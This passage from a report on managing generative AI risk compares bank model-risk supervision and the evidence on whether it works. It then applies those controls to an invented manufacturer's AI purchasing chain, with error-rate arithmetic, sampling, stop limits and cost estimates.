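The OCC's refusal to make AI a separate category supports this view, although its framework also draws on model risk management. An opinion article in American Banker argued that the April guidance leaves the job to a bank's existing functions, including procurement, legal, audit and compliance. It usefully suggested checking whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Naming a committee or department would not count.

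Existing rules already cover much of banks' use of generative AI. Tyche Consulting pointed to the agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, the OCC's standards for large banks and federal requirements on cybersecurity. A bank that already reviews its cloud provider every year can add questions about a language model to that review without creating a new department.

An ordinary supplier review may focus on whether a service is secure and available, and would probably have missed the Claude faults of 2025, when the service kept running but some answers got worse. Subtle errors are the most likely to persist and build up. An analysis by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes how putting a risk in the wrong category can create blind spots that grow over time. One of its examples is the treatment of all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe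 before the financial crisis, whether it was a company's bond or a slice of a CDO. Treating a language model as ordinary office software could be a smaller mistake of the same kind.

The OCC partly answers this objection by asking how AI changes each existing risk. That works if the credit risk team knows enough about LLMs to notice a bad summary and the technology team doesn't assume the credit team is checking.

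### Extend model risk management

Canada's supervisor will apply its model guideline to AI from May 2027. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs already validate language models by default, and Wells Fargo employees adapted the 2011 system to show how a bank could organise this work. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools on these systems, even without new federal rules.

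This approach protects against slow decline more directly than the others in this dispute, because model validators are used to comparing results with a baseline and asking what has changed. They also have a tradition of effective challenge, which procurement departments usually lack. But they would need new tests for text.

The main objection to validating every generative AI tool is the staff time it would take. If a bank has 500 tools and each validation takes one person six weeks, validating them all would take 3,000 weeks, or a year's work for about 65 people. Much of that time would go into tools that draft emails and meeting notes. If only 20 of the tools affect lending, payments or other important decisions, validating those would take less than a year's work for three people.

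Rating tools by their consequences, as the OCC suggests, would therefore make this approach practical. The bank would still have to check how staff use the other 480 tools, since a tool for drafting emails becomes part of a lending decision once an officer pastes its output into a loan file.

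## How could an ordinary company apply these controls?

A manufacturer that uses AI to choose suppliers can build up hidden errors as a bank can, but it usually has no examiners, no validation team and few records of how past decisions turned out. It could adapt banks' controls, but it should first know how well they work in banks. There is less evidence on this than one might expect after fifteen years of detailed guidance.

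### Do the controls work in banks?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of model risk management on a bank's losses. The 2011 guidance applied to large US banks all at once, so researchers had no similar banks without it to compare them with. Existing studies address related questions, such as what outside inspectors find.

For the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations of the models that 65 banks used to calculate their capital requirements. They raised more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. Few of the banks had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk. The ECB estimated that its corrections would raise risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs, by 12% for the models it examined. Some findings reflected unclear rules rather than careless banks, and banks could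 generally keep using the models. The ECB suspected that governance explained less of the difference between banks' capital figures than modelling choices did, but said it could not demonstrate this.

Banks have a motive to accept a model that understates risk, because a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan records and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, the upper figure being the same as the gap in the earlier loan example. Supervisors had to approve these models, but their approval did not remove the bias.

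A change of supervisor in 2014 came closer to an experiment, when the ECB took over the supervision of larger euro-area banks while smaller ones stayed with national authorities. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied German firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank. For the same firm, the risk weights that determine a loan's capital requirement rose by about 7 percentage points more at the banks that had moved to the ECB. Before the change, those banks had reported lower risk weights than the smaller banks, despite higher losses on loans to the same firms.

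The models did not get better at telling good borrowers from bad, and they got worse at it for safer loans. Haselmann and colleagues concluded that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them. Similarly, an outside reviewer at an ordinary company may be good at resisting optimistic figures but not know the business well enough to improve the model.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied risk management at 72 large US banking groups. Groups with stronger and more independent risk departments had smaller losses on their shares' worst trading days and did better in the financial crisis. A cautious bank might choose both safer business and stronger controls, which would produce the same pattern. Further tests suggest that caution isn't the whole explanation, though Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that its effect is very hard to separate from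 that of the controls. The study also measured risk management in general rather than the management of models.

Independent scrutiny probably helps, but nobody can say by how much, so a company should measure whether each control works in its own offices.

### Staff, cost and box-ticking

Even banks struggle to pay for and staff these controls. In a survey by the banking association ProSight (2026), 69% of respondents named cost as a barrier to more validation, and 55% named a shortage of talent. RMA's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two model developers for every validator. Many ordinary companies have no model developers or validators because they buy their AI from a supplier.

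Some of the money goes on work of little value. The consultancy KPMG complained that the 2011 guidance led banks to use much of their validation capacity on models that hardly mattered, and to run some tests mainly as a formality. KPMG advises banks on these programmes, so it has an interest in recommending a redesign, but the OCC had found a similar problem at small banks.

In ProSight's survey, 82% of respondents said a periodic review could lead to a new finding, so reviews are more than a formality. Banks have much less influence over their vendors. Only 2% of respondents said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the hidden parts of their models, yet 96% said their bank had not dropped any vendor over model risk deficiencies in three years. An ordinary company will probably have even less bargaining power.

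A company also can't copy a finished system for generative AI, because most banks don't have one. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that fewer than 30% of European banks include generative AI and agents in their model risk frameworks. In ProSight's survey, 71% of respondents said their banks used human review to control AI, while only 10% said they tested how often it made things up.

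### What a company can use instead

An ordinary company at least has a smaller task than a bank. RMA found that banks, mostly in North America, had an average of 175 quantitative models each. A mid-sized manufacturer might have ten AI uses that could cause serious harm, and for those it needs substitutes for what banks have.

| What banks have | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
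| Government examiners | An outside auditor, a large customer or an insurer | They visit rarely and can't order the company to stop |
| Validation staff | Internal audit, or trained staff from another department | They may not understand AI or the purchase |
| Recorded loan outcomes | Invoices, deliveries, returns and supplier disputes | The company never learns how a rejected supplier would have performed |

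Internal audit is the obvious choice for validation because it already has some independence. But the ECB found that some banks' audit departments had too few staff or lacked the necessary skills, and a manufacturer's is unlikely to be better equipped. A buyer from another division could supply the missing knowledge, as long as her bonus doesn't depend on the purchases she checks.

An insurer has its own money at stake and can ask for evidence of controls before covering losses from AI. But it can also exclude those losses from the policy, which protects the insurer without improving the company's decisions.

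ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in 2023, can help a company organise the work. It sets requirements for managing AI, including assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate covers the management system rather than the accuracy of each AI tool, so a certified company could still have a purchasing tool that misreads one quote in fifty.

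NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a purchasing department, mapping could mean tracing each AI step, and measuring could mean redoing a sample of orders. NIST offers no certificate, so a company has less to show its customers but can start with whichever parts it needs. Under both standards, the company decides how many errors it will tolerate and how many cases to check.

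*Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) proposes that universities adopt bank-style validation, including the ban on using a rejected model until its developers have fixed it. The paper does not test whether this works in universities.

### An invented purchasing chain

Suppose a manufacturer makes 2,000 purchases a month and uses AI for five steps in each one. The AI extracts prices and terms from suppliers' quotes, writes a comparison, checks it against company policy, recommends a supplier and drafts the order. A manager then reviews the order.

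Each step makes a material error, meaning one that affects the supplier, price or terms, in 2% of cases. If errors are independent and no later step repairs them, the compounding formula from earlier gives:

2,000 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 192 cases with at least one error

If the manager catches half of these and has them corrected, 96 faulty orders go out each month, or 4.8% of the total. The table compares ways to lower that number.

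| Control | Faulty cases before review | Faulty orders after review |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's review only | 192 | 96 |
| Add a check that catches 80% of first-step errors | 163 | 81 |
| Replace one AI step with a program that makes no errors | 155 | 78 |
| Add a check that catches 80% of errors at every step | 40 | 20 |
| Improve the manager's catch rate from 50% to 80% | 192 | 38 |

Checking the first step has a disappointing effect because errors still arise in the other four. Replacing a step helps slightly more. For example, an ordinary program could fill in the order form from the approved recommendation and would cost almost nothing to run. Improving the manager's review helps more than either, but a company would need to plant errors in the work she reviews to know whether her catch rate had reached 80%.

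A check is most useful where the next person can't see the problem, so these figures understate the benefit of the first-step check if the manager sees only what the AI has written. About 40 cases a month contain a first-step error, such as a missing clause that renews the contract automatically. She might miss all 40 and still catch 96 of the other 152 faulty cases, leaving 96 faulty orders. The first-step check would then reduce that number to about 65, roughly twice the improvement in the table.

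The company can estimate these effects from its own past cases. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose running the same task with and without a control and calculating:

effectiveness = 1 − (bad outcomes with the control ÷ bad outcomes without it)

Measured before the manager's review, the first-step check is 15% effective, and checks at every step are 79% effective. Effectiveness can also be negative, because a control can make outcomes worse. For example, a new instruction to the AI might prevent one kind of error but cause another.

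### Redoing a sample

The company could also have someone redo 100 randomly chosen approved cases each month from the original quotes. If 4.8% of orders are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.952¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If only 0.2% of cases are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error falls to about 18%, and the company would need to redo about 1,500 cases to raise it to 95%. Redoing a sample is therefore a good way to discover that a purchasing chain is unreliable, but it will probably miss rare errors unless the sample is large.

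The monthly sample also corrects few errors directly. At an error rate of 4.8%, it would find about five of the 96 faulty orders and miss the rest. Its purpose is to measure the error rate, which takes time. Five errors in one month's sample are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. After six months at the same rate, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 7%.

To judge whether AI made things worse, a manager also needs the old process's error rate. The company should redo 100 purchases that its staff handled without AI, preferably while they still remember how they did them. If 5% of those were also wrong, the AI chain may be no less accurate, though it could make different kinds of errors.

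### Register the chain and rank its uses

The company should start with a register of decisions rather than a list of AI products. The entry for this purchasing chain would list all five steps in order and record each step's inputs, model version and prompt, and who or what uses its output. The register would show that the same language model both reads the quotes and recommends the supplier, so a single change by the model's maker could affect both steps. A list of products might show only that the company uses that model.

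The register should include informal steps too, such as an employee pasting a quote into a chatbot before the official process begins. Someone also has to act on what the register records. In ProSight's survey, 59% of respondents said their banks recorded AI in a separate inventory, but 42% said they never validated the systems in it. *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking*, also from ProSight, includes the question of who is responsible for AI oversight. A company's directors should expect the answer to be one named person for each decision in the register.

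The same chain handles purchases with very different consequences, so the company should rank the purchases by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Purchase | Can the company undo an error? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Office supplies under $500 | Yes, by returning them | The monthly sample |
| A machine part made to order | Not once production starts | A check against the quote before ordering |
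| A three-year software contract | Perhaps only at renewal | A person reads the whole contract |
| First payment to a new bank account | Often not | A person calls the supplier on a known number |

Price alone is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong order could do. A $900 seal that doesn't fit could stop a production line for a week, while the company could send back $5,000 worth of the wrong chairs.

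### Keep the original documents

For the higher-ranked purchases, the manager needs the supplier's quote as well as the AI's summary. She should read the price, renewal and cancellation terms in the quote first, because people who start from a confidently worded summary may look only for confirmation that it is right. An employee checking the first step should also work from the quote.

The company should keep the quote for at least as long as the contract runs. If a dispute begins in the third year, staff will need the original to find out whether the AI misread it or the supplier broke its promise. They will also need the AI's output and model version to identify other orders with the same fault.

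### Decide in advance when to stop

*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study that found most banks unprepared to stop an AI model that goes badly wrong. The study was by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. In ProSight's survey, only 40% of respondents said their bank would pause a model after a sufficiently severe finding. People with a target to meet find it harder to stop, so the company should write down its limits before it has a reason to loosen them.

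The manufacturer could stop the chain when it finds ten or more errors in the monthly sample of 100 cases. At the usual error rate of 4.8%, chance alone would cause a stop about once in four years. If the rate doubled, the sample would reach the limit in about half of all months, and the chance of stopping within three months would be 87%. Until the chain stopped, about 96 more faulty orders than usual would go out each month.

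A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The right limit depends on how much a stop would cost the company, which is another reason to set different limits for office supplies and machine parts. Some events, such as an order to a supplier that doesn't exist, should stop the chain the first time they happen. The limits should also cover apparent improvements. If the manager suddenly stops finding errors, someone should check whether she is still reading the quotes.

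After a stop, staff should recheck orders made since the last satisfactory sample, beginning with those the company can still cancel.

### Rehearse working without the AI

A company can stop using its AI only if people can still do the work. Suppose it makes 2,000 purchases a month and each takes 45 minutes by hand, or 1,500 hours a month. If the company keeps only enough staff for 420 hours of reviewing and checking, they could handle about 560 of those purchases without AI.

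The company therefore needs to decide which purchases could wait. A one-day rehearsal each quarter would show whether staff still know how to compare quotes and can find the documents, and whether 45 minutes is still realistic. It would also give newer employees practice they wouldn't get from reviewing AI summaries.

### Do the controls cancel the gain?

The strongest practical objection to this plan is that companies buy AI to save time, and checking takes time. The invented example gives a rough idea of how much.

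| Monthly work | Hours |
|---|---|
| All purchases by hand | 1,500 |
| With AI: manager's review, 6 minutes a case | 200 |
| First-step check, 3 minutes a case | 100 |
| Redoing 100 cases, 45 minutes each | 75 |
| Quarterly rehearsal, averaged over three months | 20 |
| Register, limits and test files | 25 |
| Total with AI and controls | 420 |

Without the extra controls, AI saves 1,300 hours a month. The controls take 220 of those hours, about 17%, leaving a saving of 1,080 hours before setup costs and the AI supplier's fees. Orders would still go out quickly, because only the review and the first-step check delay a normal order, and together they take nine minutes instead of 45.

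The objection is much stronger when AI saves less time. If it saved ten minutes a case, or about 333 hours a month, the same controls would use up two-thirds of that time. The company might then check only its higher-ranked purchases. If those made up a fifth of the total, the first-step check would take 20 hours instead of 100. Where even limited checking takes more time than the AI saves, the company should leave that step to people or to an ordinary program.

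A check's value also depends on the cost of the faulty orders it prevents. At $50 an hour, the first-step check costs $5,000 a month and prevents about 15 faulty orders, so it is worthwhile if the average faulty order costs more than about $340. If the manager can't see first-step errors herself, the check prevents about 31 faulty orders and breaks even at about $160 each. It would probably be well worth the money for parts made to order, but not for office supplies.

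Many companies couldn't do this calculation today, because they haven't measured what AI saves them. Banks also have no clear way to measure the return on AI agents, according to *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026). A company can find out whether the controls cost too much if it records how long purchases take and how many go wrong before it introduces AI. Without those records, it can easily count the hours spent on checking but can't see the losses that checking prevents, so a manager under pressure to cut costs will probably cut the checks first.
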